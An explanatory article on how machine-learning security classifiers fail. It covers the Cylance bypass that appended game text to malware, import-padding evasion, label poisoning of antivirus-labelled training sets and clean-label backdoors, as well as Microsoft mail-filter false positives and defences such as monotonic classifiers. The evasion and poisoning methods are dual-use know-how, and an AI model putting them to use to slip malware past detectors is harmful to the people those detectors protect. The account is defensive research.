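Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Cylance's product scored a Windows program. The product measured properties of the file, such as its timestamp, its structure and the text it contained, and turned them into 7,000 numbers. A neural network converted these into 256 numbers, then into another 256, and finally into a single score from −1 (malicious) to +1 (safe). The product's log showed the score multiplied by 1,000.

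Cylance's software compared a file's score with a threshold to decide whether the file could run. BlackBerry bought Cylance in 2019, and its *Cylance Engine Integration Guide* (2024), written for a later version, suggests treating files that score below −0.6 as malware, those from −0.6 to 0 as suspicious and those above 0 as safe. *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval*, a Cylance patent by Luan, Wolff and Wallace (2019), describes how the software then prevents files it has judged malicious from opening or running.

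Cylance also had ways to overrule the model when it wrongly flagged a legitimate program. The patent describes centroids, which are points in the space of feature values. If a file lies within a set distance of a centroid, the software can reclassify it from malicious to harmless. The engine can also keep a list of allowed files, identified by their hashes (fingerprints that change if any part of the file changes). These files skip the model and receive a score of 1.0.

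### A preference for one game

The researchers first considered disguising malware as one of the programs on the exception list. They dropped the idea because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. But the list included a popular online game, and they suspected that Cylance had later retrained the main model to accept it. If so, the model might have learned to treat the game's text as a sign that a file was safe.

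A program can contain text that it never uses, so adding text to malware is easy and doesn't change what the malware does. When the researchers added text from the game to a version of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, its score rose from −852 to 999. In BlackBerry's customer guide, a score of 0.6 means 60% confidence that a file is good, so the new score meant almost complete confidence that the password stealer was harmless.

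The bias was in the main model, so deleting the game's entry from the exception list would not have removed it. The list only showed the researchers where to look. Their explanation of how the bias arose is a plausible guess. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, said in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) that it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of features learned from good files. A correction meant to prevent false positives appears to have led to false negatives.

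### How many files got through

Skylight Cyber tested the method on the Center for Internet Security's top ten malware programs for May 2019, and all ten got past the product. It then tested 384 malicious files from online collections. Published success rates for this larger set range from 83% to 90%, mostly because there were two runs.

In the first run, according to Vice, about 84% of the files evaded detection, and the average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63. SecurityWeek reported the rate as "over 83%", and both figures fit 321 or 322 of the 384 files. In the second run, the researchers added more of the same text. The average score rose to 0.75, and 340 files (88.54%) passed as safe. Skylight Cyber rounded this to "close to 90%" in its summary, and many news reports repeated that figure.

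Cylance's internal tests found that the bypass worked only 50% of the time, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice about the flaw. The notice does not explain the difference between the two rates, but it says an attacker would need little effort at either one. The model was also on the customer's own computer, so an attacker with a copy of the product could check each file's score before using it and discard any that the model still flagged.

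The researchers also ran modified files on virtual machines protected by the product, and it did not block them. This evidence is more complete than that from most of the attacks on cars, where researchers often measured only the classifier's label.

### A favourable score as a single point of failure

The model gave too much weight to something an attacker could easily add, and the system's other checks did not catch the mistake. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight Cyber's chief executive, partly blamed the lack of backup signatures (patterns from known malware) or heuristics (rules about suspicious behaviour) to double-check the score. Permeh replied that the product did use both, but that the AI took precedence.

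That order of precedence can matter more than the number of checks. Suppose a model misses 5% of malware and a signature scanner misses 40%, with independent errors. If either can block a file, only 2% of malware gets through. If an attack then raises the model's miss rate to 89%, about 36% gets through. But if a favourable score from the model overrides the scanner, the full 89% gets through. Cylance's exact rule is not public, but the virtual-machine tests suggest that it was closer to letting the score override other checks.

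Letting either check block a file also increases false positives, as with a car that brakes when either of two sensors reports an obstacle. Complaints about blocked programs are a strong reason to add exceptions, but malware that goes unnoticed produces no complaints.

Exceptions differ in how much they let through. An allowed hash covers one exact file, while a centroid covers a group of similar files. A learned bias in the model can cover almost any file with the right features. It does not appear on any list, so an administrator cannot review or delete it.

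BlackBerry's help page *Cylance score* explains that the product treats files on the customer's global safe list as safe, even if the model would have flagged them, and leaves them out of the management console. If somebody adds a malicious file to that list by mistake, an analyst watching the console will not see it.

Other signs of trust can fail in the same way. Windows has features that allow or block programs according to their reputation. Dark Reading's *Attackers Use Multiple Techniques to Bypass Reputation-Based Security* reports several ways around them, including signing malware with a valid digital signature.

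### Cylance's reply and the fix

Skylight Cyber published its findings on July 18, 2019, without warning Cylance first. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called this irresponsible. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity, in *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that Skylight considered its finding "a passive bypass" and not a software vulnerability. That is a weak reason for giving no warning, since customers were exposed either way.

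On July 21 BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that it was a "universal bypass". It said the technique could get past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and pointed to other protections such as memory defence and script control. Skylight Cyber used "universal" to mean that one simple method worked on almost any malicious program. The two descriptions can both be true, but the method worked on 340 of 384 files, so it was not limited to unusual circumstances.

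BlackBerry's fix added tampering checks to the software that extracts features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center recorded that products connected to Cylance's services should have received the patch automatically from July 21.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the text that Skylight Cyber had used, but doubted it would stop similar methods. It thought attackers could "almost certainly" still exploit the remaining features, reasoning partly from attacks on image classifiers, such as those in cars. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such attacks harder.

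BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to try the original techniques and some others on the updated product. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (September 6, 2019), the product's machine-learning features blocked every variation. The announcement does not give the number of files tested or the update's effect on false positives. Ashkenazy had warned that false positives would make retraining difficult, because the preference for games was there for a reason.

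A day later, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that the firm could not test the company edition. SE Labs had tested the company edition, so both reports could be true.

The Cylance score is still in use, now in Aurora Protect Desktop. Arctic Wolf's *Unsafe and abnormal files* describes a scale on which higher numbers are worse, with 60 to 100 meaning "unsafe" and 1 to 59 "abnormal". Customers can set the product to quarantine files in either group automatically.

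### Evasion in 2026

*Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) tested a different feature that is easy to add to, the list of operating-system functions that a Windows program may call, known as its imports. Many classifiers use imports because a program that imports encryption and network functions looks different from a text editor. But a program can list functions it never uses, just as it can contain text it never uses.

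The researchers collected 3,799 Windows program files, of which 678 were malware and the rest belonged to five categories of ordinary software, such as office or security tools. Their detector combined four classifiers and recognised 87.5% of the malware. For each malicious file, a second model chose imports to add, without removing any, so that the file would resemble the ordinary category it was already closest to. The attacker needed similar training data and had to know which features the detector used, but did not need access to its internal settings.

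The table shows the share of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

| Imports added | Chosen for each file | Most common in the target category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Random imports made almost no difference, so the choice of imports mattered much more than the number. The 30% figure is a rough average, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between runs. Of the files that evaded detection with 20 chosen imports, 99% were assigned to the intended category. This could matter if a company gives security tools, for example, more freedom than other programs, though Dautartas and colleagues did not test that.

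They also added 50 imports to each of ten real malware files and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, and the average reduction per file was 54.5%. They had not designed the attack for any of these engines. But ten files is a small sample, and adding imports required rebuilding part of each file. Without a comparison using random imports, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the chosen imports rather than the rebuilding.

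The average also hides large differences between engines. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of ten leading antivirus products resisted its altered malware, while some engines on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. *PhantomCall* (2026) altered the internal structure of malicious programs and tested 5,029 of them on three commercial engines, which missed only 14% to 18% of them. It attributes the low miss rates to the engines' use of evidence that the changes left alone, including text, behaviour and imports. An attacker who also changed the imports would weaken one of those checks.

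### Evidence that an attacker cannot cancel

Layered detection works best when an attacker has to do something different to evade each layer. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes running suspicious files in an isolated machine and giving the classifier a record of what they do, such as deleting files or opening network connections. Adding unused text and imports to a file does not change that behaviour. The CERT Coordination Center also recommended checks outside the computer, such as on the email server. Skylight Cyber favoured combining machine learning with older methods, but noted that this gives up some of the appeal of a pure AI product, which was supposed to need few updates and little computing power.

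Another defence changes the classifier so that added features cannot help the attacker. Suppose a detector adds points for suspicious features, subtracts points for reassuring ones, and blocks any file with 5 points or more. An attacker can lower a malicious file's score from 8 to 3 by adding ten reassuring features that each subtract half a point. If the detector never subtracts points, nothing the attacker adds can bring the score below 8.

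In a monotonic classifier, the malware score f must satisfy f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever no feature value in the list x′ is lower than the corresponding value in x. This guarantee covers only attackers who can raise feature values but not lower them. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that any robust classifier can be rewritten in this form if engineers first process the features suitably.

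The drawback is that harmless features can no longer lower a program's score. A legitimate backup program may encrypt files and contact a server, which earns it 6 points in the example above. Engineers then have to either accept the false positive or raise the threshold and miss some malware.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this loss in detection on data from over a million programs. They kept only features that an attacker could not easily change in the direction that makes a program look safer. With about 1% false positives, the monotonic classifier caught 62% of malware, compared with 75% for an ordinary classifier that used all the features.

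They then combined the two types, blocking a file if either classifier flagged it. To keep false positives near 1%, they had to make both thresholds stricter. The combination caught 73% of malware, nearly as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotonic classifier accounted for 56%, which an attacker could not disguise with easy changes. Detection of the other 17% was still vulnerable to such changes.

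Those figures depend on the assumptions that nobody has poisoned the training labels and that Incer and colleagues were right about which changes are easy for an attacker to make. They treated a trusted company's digital signature as nearly impossible for a malware author to obtain. But Microsoft reported in 2019 that attackers had obtained trusted certificates by impersonating legitimate businesses, and that some versions of the LockerGoga ransomware carried valid signatures.

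Microsoft's monotonic models ignore such certificates. The company began using these models in late 2018, before the Cylance bypass, and later cited the game-text attack as the kind they are meant to stop. They catch less malware overall than Microsoft's ordinary models, so the company runs both. It said that one monotonic model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that its other models missed.

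Researchers are still trying to make monotonic detectors more accurate. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) replace the usual sum over a file's features with a maximum, so that an attacker cannot outweigh the strongest malicious evidence by adding harmless features. They report that no attack they tested evaded monotonic detectors, even when the attacker knew the design, but that such detectors often perform much worse on unaltered files. An attacker can still try to remove or rewrite the suspicious parts of the malware, but this takes more work and may stop it from functioning.

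## Exchange Online, 2025–2026: one wrong verdict, many blocked messages

Filters in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, have repeatedly flagged ordinary messages and links as spam or phishing. This is the opposite of the error in the Cylance bypass, where a wrong score let malware run. Several Microsoft products act on the same verdict, so one mistake can hide a message, block a link in a chat and lead an administrator to investigate an attack that never happened.

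### From verdict to action

Exchange Online's filters examine each message's sender, text, attachments and links, and give the message a verdict such as spam, phishing or malware. The organisation's settings then determine whether the message goes to the recipient's junk folder or into quarantine, a store outside the mailbox. If the verdict changes after delivery, a feature called zero-hour auto purge can remove the message from the inbox.

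A verdict on a link can affect more than one message, because the same link can appear in many. According to BleepingComputer, Microsoft's Safe Links feature rewrites the links in incoming mail and checks the destination when somebody clicks. It also checks links in Office apps and in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software. A link can therefore stop working even after the filters have correctly delivered the message.

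If someone clicks a link that Microsoft later judges malicious, administrators receive an alert in the portal for Defender, Microsoft's security software. The alert may also appear in Sentinel, which collects security data from many products.

| Action | Effect of a false positive | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Junk filing | The recipient may overlook the message | The recipient moves it back |
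| Quarantine | The message is missing from the mailbox | Somebody releases it, or Microsoft delivers it again |
| Removal after delivery | The message disappears from the inbox | Somebody restores it |
| Blocked click | The link does not open | Microsoft corrects the verdict |
| Administrator alert | An analyst investigates a harmless click | Nothing recovers the time spent |

If a quarantined message, a blocked click and an alert about the same link all come from one verdict, together they are no stronger as evidence than that verdict alone. An administrator who sees all three may mistake them for separate pieces of evidence.

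More systems are also using these verdicts. Microsoft's *MC1150984* (2025) announced that Teams would show warnings on messages with links flagged as spam, phishing or malware. A warning does less harm than a block, but a wrong one can still mislead people.

### Five incidents

The table covers five incidents that Microsoft acknowledged. Each duration runs from the start time Microsoft gave to the reported end or, for the September 2025 incident, to one of Microsoft's last updates.

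| Start | Duration | What the filters wrongly flagged | Cause Microsoft gave | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 22, 2025 | 2 days | Mail with Adobe links | Machine-learning model | Reprocessed the links and changed the model's logic |
| April 25, 2025 | 6 days | Mail from Gmail accounts | Machine-learning model | Went back to the previous model |
| September 5, 2025 | More than 4 days | Over 6,000 web addresses | Anti-spam service | Unblocked the addresses and replayed messages |
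| February 5, 2026 | 7.5 days | Mail with legitimate links | Updated rule for links | Unblocked the links and released the mail |
| September 2, 2026 | 7.4 hours | Google search links | "Inaccurate security classification" | Corrected the classification |

Microsoft has not said how many people these incidents affected, so their total harm is unknown.

### April 2025: two model errors in a week

The first incident produced false alerts about clicks on Adobe links. According to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam*, Microsoft blamed a model that had marked legitimate messages as spam "due to their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks".

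The similarity was probably real, because criminals send phishing links through trusted document-sharing services and many spammers have Gmail accounts. But most mail with these features is harmless, so a model that gives them too much weight will produce many false positives. Microsoft's explanation does not cover what had changed on April 22.

Microsoft repaired the damage with "Replay Time Travel", which apparently means running the affected links through the filters again. This could not undo the most serious known effect, which happened outside Microsoft's systems, on ANY.RUN, a service where people open suspicious files and links on an isolated computer to see what they do. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reported that after Defender flagged the Adobe links, ANY.RUN's users uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files with sensitive data from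 hundreds of companies. Checking the links was a sensible response to a security warning, but it exposed the documents behind them until ANY.RUN made the analyses private. In Sculley and colleagues' terms, the service had become an undeclared consumer of Microsoft's verdict.

The Gmail incident began a day after Microsoft closed the Adobe one. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* reports that Microsoft gave the same explanation and that Exchange Online moved legitimate messages to junk folders. A copy of Microsoft's status list in Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025) describes the messages as quarantined, so Exchange Online may have handled them differently in different organisations.

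On May 1 Microsoft reported that going back to the previous model had solved the problem. A rollback removes every mistake that the new version introduced, including those nobody has reported, but it also lets through any new spam that only the new version caught. Six days seems slow to restore a model that already worked, though the published accounts don't show how much of that time Microsoft spent on diagnosis.

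Meanwhile, users and administrators could create allow rules to keep Gmail messages out of the junk folder. These rules have the same weakness as Cylance's exceptions. A rule that covers all Gmail addresses also covers every spammer who uses one, and somebody has to remember to delete it afterwards.

A few days later, Microsoft had the opposite fault. Hiroshima University's copy for May 5 lists potential phishing messages that went to junk folders instead of quarantine, where they would have been harder to open. There is no evidence that the rollback caused this.

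### September 2025: a quick diagnosis and a slow recovery

On September 5 an anti-spam service began flagging web addresses contained within other web addresses. These are common in legitimate mail. For example, a tracking link in a newsletter often contains the address of the page it leads to. Microsoft's *MO1148487* (2025) lists effects on both Exchange Online and Teams: people could not open the links, some messages went to quarantine, and administrators received false alerts about link clicks.

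Microsoft identified the cause about six hours after the fault began, but was still replaying messages more than four days later. According to its updates, collected in IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft 365* (2025), Microsoft planned to unblock the addresses before replaying the messages. Otherwise, a filter that still had the wrong verdict could catch the same messages again. But the unblocking ran late, and some addresses were not processed properly. Others took longer than expected to pass through Microsoft's machine-learning models. On September 7 engineers found a separate fault that was preventing full recovery, and on September 9 they reported another group of affected addresses.

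Releasing everything in quarantine would have been faster but dangerous, because it also holds real attacks. Suppose quarantine holds 10,000 phishing messages and a faulty filter adds 100,000 legitimate ones. Releasing everything would deliver all the phishing. If Microsoft instead screens the messages again with a classifier that catches 99% of phishing, 100 phishing messages still get through, and any legitimate messages the classifier flags stay in quarantine.

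### February 2026: a delayed rollback

The longest of the five incidents began on February 5, 2026, at 00:26 UTC. Microsoft first blamed "ever-evolving criteria" for identifying suspicious mail. In its closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), Microsoft gave the preliminary cause as an updated URL rule meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing.

According to the news summary *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), the main finding of Microsoft's preliminary post-incident report was a logic error in a system for detecting new attempts to steal passwords. The system flagged thousands of legitimate links, which stopped users from opening them in email and Teams, sent messages to quarantine and produced false alerts. Further bugs in Microsoft's security signature systems then delayed the rollback.

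Microsoft first put the affected links on an allow list. Early on February 6 it expected that new messages were no longer at risk, but a day later some customers reported that more messages had been quarantined, according to IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft 365* (2026). An allow list corrects only the mistakes engineers have already found, so a faulty rule that is still running can flag other links. On February 9 Microsoft found a problem with the unblocking, which it had to fix before releasing the mail. It confirmed early on February 12 that no more messages were going into quarantine, and released the last quarantined messages that day.

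Recovery can be much faster. In August 2024, Exchange Online quarantined messages containing images after falsely matching them to a malware signature. Spam Resource's *Microsoft 365 was quarantining some image-containing emails (EX873252)* (2024) reported that the incident lasted about four hours. According to SC Magazine, Microsoft said it had unblocked and automatically replayed more than 99% of the affected messages.

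### Model or rule?

Microsoft attributed the Adobe and Gmail incidents to a trained model and the February 2026 incident to a rule. For the September 2025 incident, it blamed an anti-spam service without saying what kind of logic had failed, and its updates mentioned machine-learning models only as part of the recovery. The "inaccurate security classification" of September 2026 could have come from a model, a rule or an entry on a list.

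News reports have blurred these differences. Rankiteo (2026), describing the February incident as of February 10, blamed "an overly aggressive machine learning model", although Microsoft had named a URL rule as the preliminary cause three days earlier. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the reliability of trained classifiers but good evidence about what happens after a wrong verdict, because the quarantine works the same way whichever component produced the verdict.

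The faulty rule took longer to deal with than either faulty model, although a rule might seem easier to repair. An engineer can read a rule and delete the faulty condition, while a model's mistake may be spread across thousands of learned numbers, which is one reason to replace the whole model with an earlier version. The software for withdrawing a change and correcting its effects seems to have mattered more than whether the change was to a rule or a model, but a handful of incidents cannot establish this in general.

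### Duration and damage

The Gmail incident lasted about three times as long as the Adobe one, but a recipient can move a message out of the junk folder, while nobody can undo the disclosure of a confidential document to a stranger. Duration is therefore a poor measure of a fault's harm, which depends more on which systems act on the verdict and whether anyone can reverse their actions.

Replay is also only a partial remedy. An invoice is usually still useful five days late, but a login code or an invitation to a same-day meeting is not.

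The Google incident was short, but users had few ways around the block. Born (2026) reports in *MO1465962* that copying a link and pasting it into a browser did not bypass the warning. The copied address was probably the one Safe Links had rewritten, so it still led to the same check. Typing the search into Google again would have worked. BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft first acknowledged the problem at 10:30 UTC, 13 minutes after the end time Microsoft later gave.

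By default, Exchange Online quarantines a message it judges with high confidence to be phishing, even if the customer has put the sender on an allowed list. This protects people when a colleague's account has been hacked, but it gives administrators less power to correct Microsoft's mistakes. The verdict overrides other evidence, as Cylance's favourable scores did.

### Testing a filter before it can block mail

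After the Gmail, February and Google incidents, Microsoft said it would look for ways to reduce similar false positives, but it did not specify any measures in those notices. Three established methods would limit the harm from a faulty update, but each would also weaken security.

Staged release applies a change to a small share of users first. Suppose a service carries a billion legitimate messages a day and a faulty rule would quarantine one in 1,000 of them. Releasing the rule to everyone would quarantine a million messages on the first day, while releasing it to 1% of mailboxes would quarantine 10,000. But a phishing campaign may be over before the rule reaches the other 99%.

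Somebody also has to notice the fault at the first stage. A filter that blocks Gmail will draw complaints almost immediately, but a fault spread over 6,000 less common addresses may cause only one or two odd cases in each organisation, so engineers would have to look for a rise in the total across organisations. The trial's limits must also apply to every downstream system. If a rule on trial in 1% of mailboxes writes its verdicts to a list that Teams and Safe Links use everywhere, the rule can affect users outside that 1%.

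Microsoft stages the release of some features that use these verdicts. The Teams warnings had a public preview in September 2025, with general release planned for November. A button for reporting wrongly flagged links followed a similar schedule, according to Microsoft's *MC1147984*, so most Teams users would not have had it during the September incident.

In a trial run without enforcement, the new filter examines live mail and records what it would have done, while the old filter still makes the decisions. Cisco describes an intrusion-prevention system in this kind of mode, which logged "Would block" and let the traffic pass. The new filter's false positives therefore do no harm during the trial. But nobody complains about them either, because no mail goes missing, so engineers have to find the mistakes in the log themselves. They could start with links that the new filter would block but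 that many organisations have used for years without trouble.

A cap on how much mail one new verdict may block is an example of the action limits that Sculley and colleagues recommend. Suppose a new rule may quarantine 1,000 messages before a person has to approve it, and it flags 50,000 before anyone reviews it. The cap keeps 49,000 legitimate messages out of quarantine if the rule is wrong, but it lets 49,000 phishing messages reach inboxes if the rule is right. If 2% of the recipients click, that is 980 people.

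Holding the excess messages for a short time would avoid both outcomes. A delay is still disruptive. In another 2026 incident, EX1467029, an anti-spam model slowed mail between Exchange Online and outside addresses. But according to Suped, new mail went through normally once Microsoft had allowlisted the affected senders and disabled the model. A queue is also easier to recover from than a quarantine, because queued messages are already on their way to the recipient.

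## Antivirus labels used to train other malware detectors

Many developers of malware detectors label their training files with the verdicts of existing antivirus engines, which they treat as "ground truth", so their detectors learn the engines' errors too. An attacker can exploit this by uploading files that the engines will mislabel and waiting for a developer to train on them. Once a developer has trained a detector on a wrong verdict, the error is much harder to correct than the mistakes of Microsoft's mail filters were, because Microsoft controlled both the filters and the systems that acted on their verdicts.

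### How verdicts become ground truth

The labels usually come from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines and lets subscribers download the files and results. *MH-1M* (2025) explains that the service reports only how many engines flagged a file, such as 34 of 72, and gives no overall label. Whoever builds the dataset has to turn that count into "malicious" or "harmless".

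Researchers have no agreed rule for turning antivirus verdicts into training labels. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. In 50 of them, one engine's verdict was enough to label a file malicious. Nine papers required two to four engines, and 15 required five or more. Ten trusted only a hand-picked group of engines, but they picked different groups. *MH-1M* recommends a threshold of four. A file that two engines flag is therefore labeled malware in some datasets and harmless in others. If a developer instead relies on a single company's engine, that engine's mistakes go directly into the labels.

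### When several votes come from one engine

Voting reduces errors only if the voters make different ones. Suppose five antivirus products each wrongly flag 2% of harmless files, and a file counts as malware if at least three flag it. If their errors are independent, the chance that a harmless file gets three or more votes is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or about one in 13,000. Now suppose three of the products run the same engine and always agree. One mistake by that engine supplies all three votes, and the other two products can never outvote it. The error rate goes back up to 2%, the same as for a single product.

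| Voting rule | Harmless files labelled malicious |
|---|---|
| One product | 2% |
| Three of five, independent errors | 0.008% |
| Three of five, with three sharing an engine | 2% |
| One vote per engine, two of three | 0.12% |

The same happens with missed malware. If each product misses 10% of malware, a majority vote of five independent products misses 0.9%, but the shared engine raises that back to 10%.

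Antivirus products often share engines. The *Malware Protection Test* (2026) by AV-Comparatives, an independent testing organisation, covered 20 consumer products, ten of which run on three engines. The accompanying *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists six products that flagged a harmless program called Singbox, enough to label it malware under a threshold of four votes. All six use either Avast's engine or Avira's, so with one vote per engine, Singbox would get two votes and be labelled harmless.

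*ClarAVy* (2025), a tool for naming malware families, merges votes in this way, but merging does not always remove a false majority. Fifteen of the 20 products flagged Thinkgrinder, another harmless program, and it still had eight of 13 votes after merging. Some of that agreement may come from copying. AV-Comparatives complains that companies defend false alarms by pointing out that other engines flagged the same file, and calls this "copycat behaviour".

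Kaspersky Lab demonstrated in 2010 that antivirus companies copied one another's labels. According to Silicon UK's *Kaspersky Denies ‘False Positive’ Campaign Against Rivals*, the company sent VirusTotal ten harmless files that it had declared dangerous, and within a week and a half other companies had declared all ten dangerous too. In 2015 Reuters reported allegations that Kaspersky had deliberately misled its rivals through VirusTotal. The company denied this and said it was a victim too, because an unknown party had tricked it in November 2012 into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform.

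### Making harmless Android apps look malicious

Antivirus engines often recognise malware by a known fragment. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) added such fragments to harmless Android apps, in a place that common machine-learning detectors ignore. The fragment does nothing when the app runs, but it can make an engine flag the whole file. In their threat model, the attacker can alter and upload apps but has no access to the engines or to the detector that somebody later trains. The attacker needs to know what common detectors ignore.

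Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. At least one engine flagged each app, and on average 13 of the 62 engines did. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had repackaged without a fragment, and no engine flagged any of them. To avoid contaminating other people's datasets, they then asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 files and simulated the rest of the attack.

The simulation used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and 80% of the apps were for training. Lan and colleagues labelled some of the harmless training apps as malicious and retrained five detectors. The table shows how much malware each detector caught with its threshold set to allow 1% false positives.

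| Detector | No poison | 1% of training set | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 92.4% | 91.4% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
| Neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| Boosted decision trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Random forest (MaMaDroid features) | 85.8% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Random forest (MalScan features) | 88.4% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

With 1% poison, the detectors lost two percentage points at most. The paper's summary reports a larger loss of 15%, but under stricter false-positive limits. At a false-positive limit of 0.1%, the neural network's detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points between repeats, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Heavier poisoning clearly did serious damage to two of the five detectors. When the neural network's threshold was set to catch 95% of malware, 10% poison also raised the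 share of harmless apps it wrongly flagged from 2.1% to 11.1%.

Getting detectors to flag one chosen app as malware takes far fewer files. Lan and colleagues added five altered copies of TikTok, labelled as malware, which made up 0.015% of the training set. At the 1% false-positive setting, four of the detectors then flagged the genuine app in every repeat, and the neural network did so in 80% of them. Overall detection hardly changed. At the 0.1% setting, the linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 copies, but it also missed about 40% of real malware. The researchers targeted only TikTok, and they altered feature values rather than building working apps.

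### Changing the label but not the features

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, designed an attack that does not require knowing what the later detector ignores. The attack works because an antivirus engine may base its verdict on a few bytes, while a learned detector usually combines evidence from much of the file. A tiny change can therefore reverse the engine's verdict while barely affecting the evidence the learned detector uses.

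An attacker can produce altered copies of malware that antivirus engines label harmless, or altered copies of a harmless program that they label malicious. A detector trained on enough of these copies then misclassifies the original, unaltered file. The attacker only has to submit files and see the verdicts, but the attack fails unless someone collects those files for training.

Yang and colleagues used 241,070 Windows files, about half of them malicious. Thirteen antivirus engines supplied the labels, and a file counted as harmless only if all 13 agreed. The researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless targets, which all eight of their machine-learning detectors classified correctly before the attack. The table gives the average results after retraining.

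| Poisoned copies per target | Share of training set, all targets | Malicious targets missed | Harmless targets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 70% | 71% |
| 25 | 1.0% | 84% | 80% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 85% | 81% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 97% | 88% |

The results in the last row come from training sets with 3.7% poison in total. The 0.06% that the paper emphasises is the share for each target. In tests with one target at a time, 0.06% was enough to make all eight detectors miss the WannaCry ransomware in one case and flag a genuine component of Kaspersky's antivirus software in another.

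Using 13 engines gave little more protection than using one. Detectors trained only on Microsoft Defender's labels missed 98% of the malicious targets and flagged 97% of the harmless ones. Two of the 13, Avast and AVG, share an engine, so the 13 were not fully independent.

The results on VirusTotal itself were less even. Altered harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 25.9, enough for most thresholds in use to label them malware. Altered malware fell from 52.4 detections to 29.4, so most datasets would still label it correctly. The low thresholds explain much of the difference. With a threshold of four, an attacker has to fool only four engines to get a harmless file labeled malware, but 49 to hide malware that 52 engines detect. Mislabeling harmless files is therefore the more realistic danger for now. The 97% figure for missed malware depends on the smaller set of engines.

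### Damage that appears after retraining

Errors caused by poisoned labels are harder to trace than those in the Exchange Online and Cylance cases. When Exchange Online misjudged a link, people soon noticed missing messages, and engineers could look up the verdict responsible. An attacker who evades a detector at run time, as in the Cylance bypass, leaves an altered file to examine. An attacker who poisons labels never touches the detector, and the file that the detector later gets wrong is genuine. The altered copies that caused the error may be months old and sit among hundreds of thousands of other files in a training archive, and no log links them to the error.

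Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. In the Windows study, the detectors' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.43% before the attack on the 60 targets and 97.37% after it.

An antivirus company may correct its verdict, but the old label stays in every dataset that copied it. Zhu and colleagues found that 104 of the 115 papers took a single snapshot of VirusTotal's results. Datasets can also stay in use for years. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) used training files from EMBER 2018, whose labels come from VirusTotal. Going back to the previous model, as Microsoft did after the Gmail incident, works only if that model was trained before the poisoned data arrived. If the developer then retrains on the same archive, the error returns.

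Neither poisoning study attacked a detector in use. The 2012 Kaspersky incident is better evidence that uploads to a shared service can cause false alarms in a real product, though it is unclear from the available accounts whether machine learning was involved.

### A second model that looks for drift

Malware changes, so a detector gradually goes out of date. A drift detector is a second model that picks out new files unlike the training data. Analysts can check these files, and developers can retrain the first detector on them.

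Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested whether this second model stops an attack on the first. In their test, an analyst inspects the 500 most unusual files from a month's collection and blocks any malware among them. The attacker's malware therefore has to pass as harmless and stay out of the 500. The poison in this study consisted of correctly labelled harmless programs with an added pattern, which trained the classifier to treat malware as harmless when it had the same pattern.

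The strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the classifier alone. They succeeded less often when the drift detector was CADE, which measures how far a file is from typical harmless and malicious ones. Larger alterations fooled the classifier more often but could also make the malware look more unusual. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attacks less successful, because CADE's model moved those files away from the typical harmless file as it learned to tell them apart.

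Another drift detector, Transcendent, only partly contained the attack, and it gave less protection when it used the internal values of the classifier under attack. In the Windows tests, evasion succeeded much more often in that setup than when Transcendent used a separately trained model.

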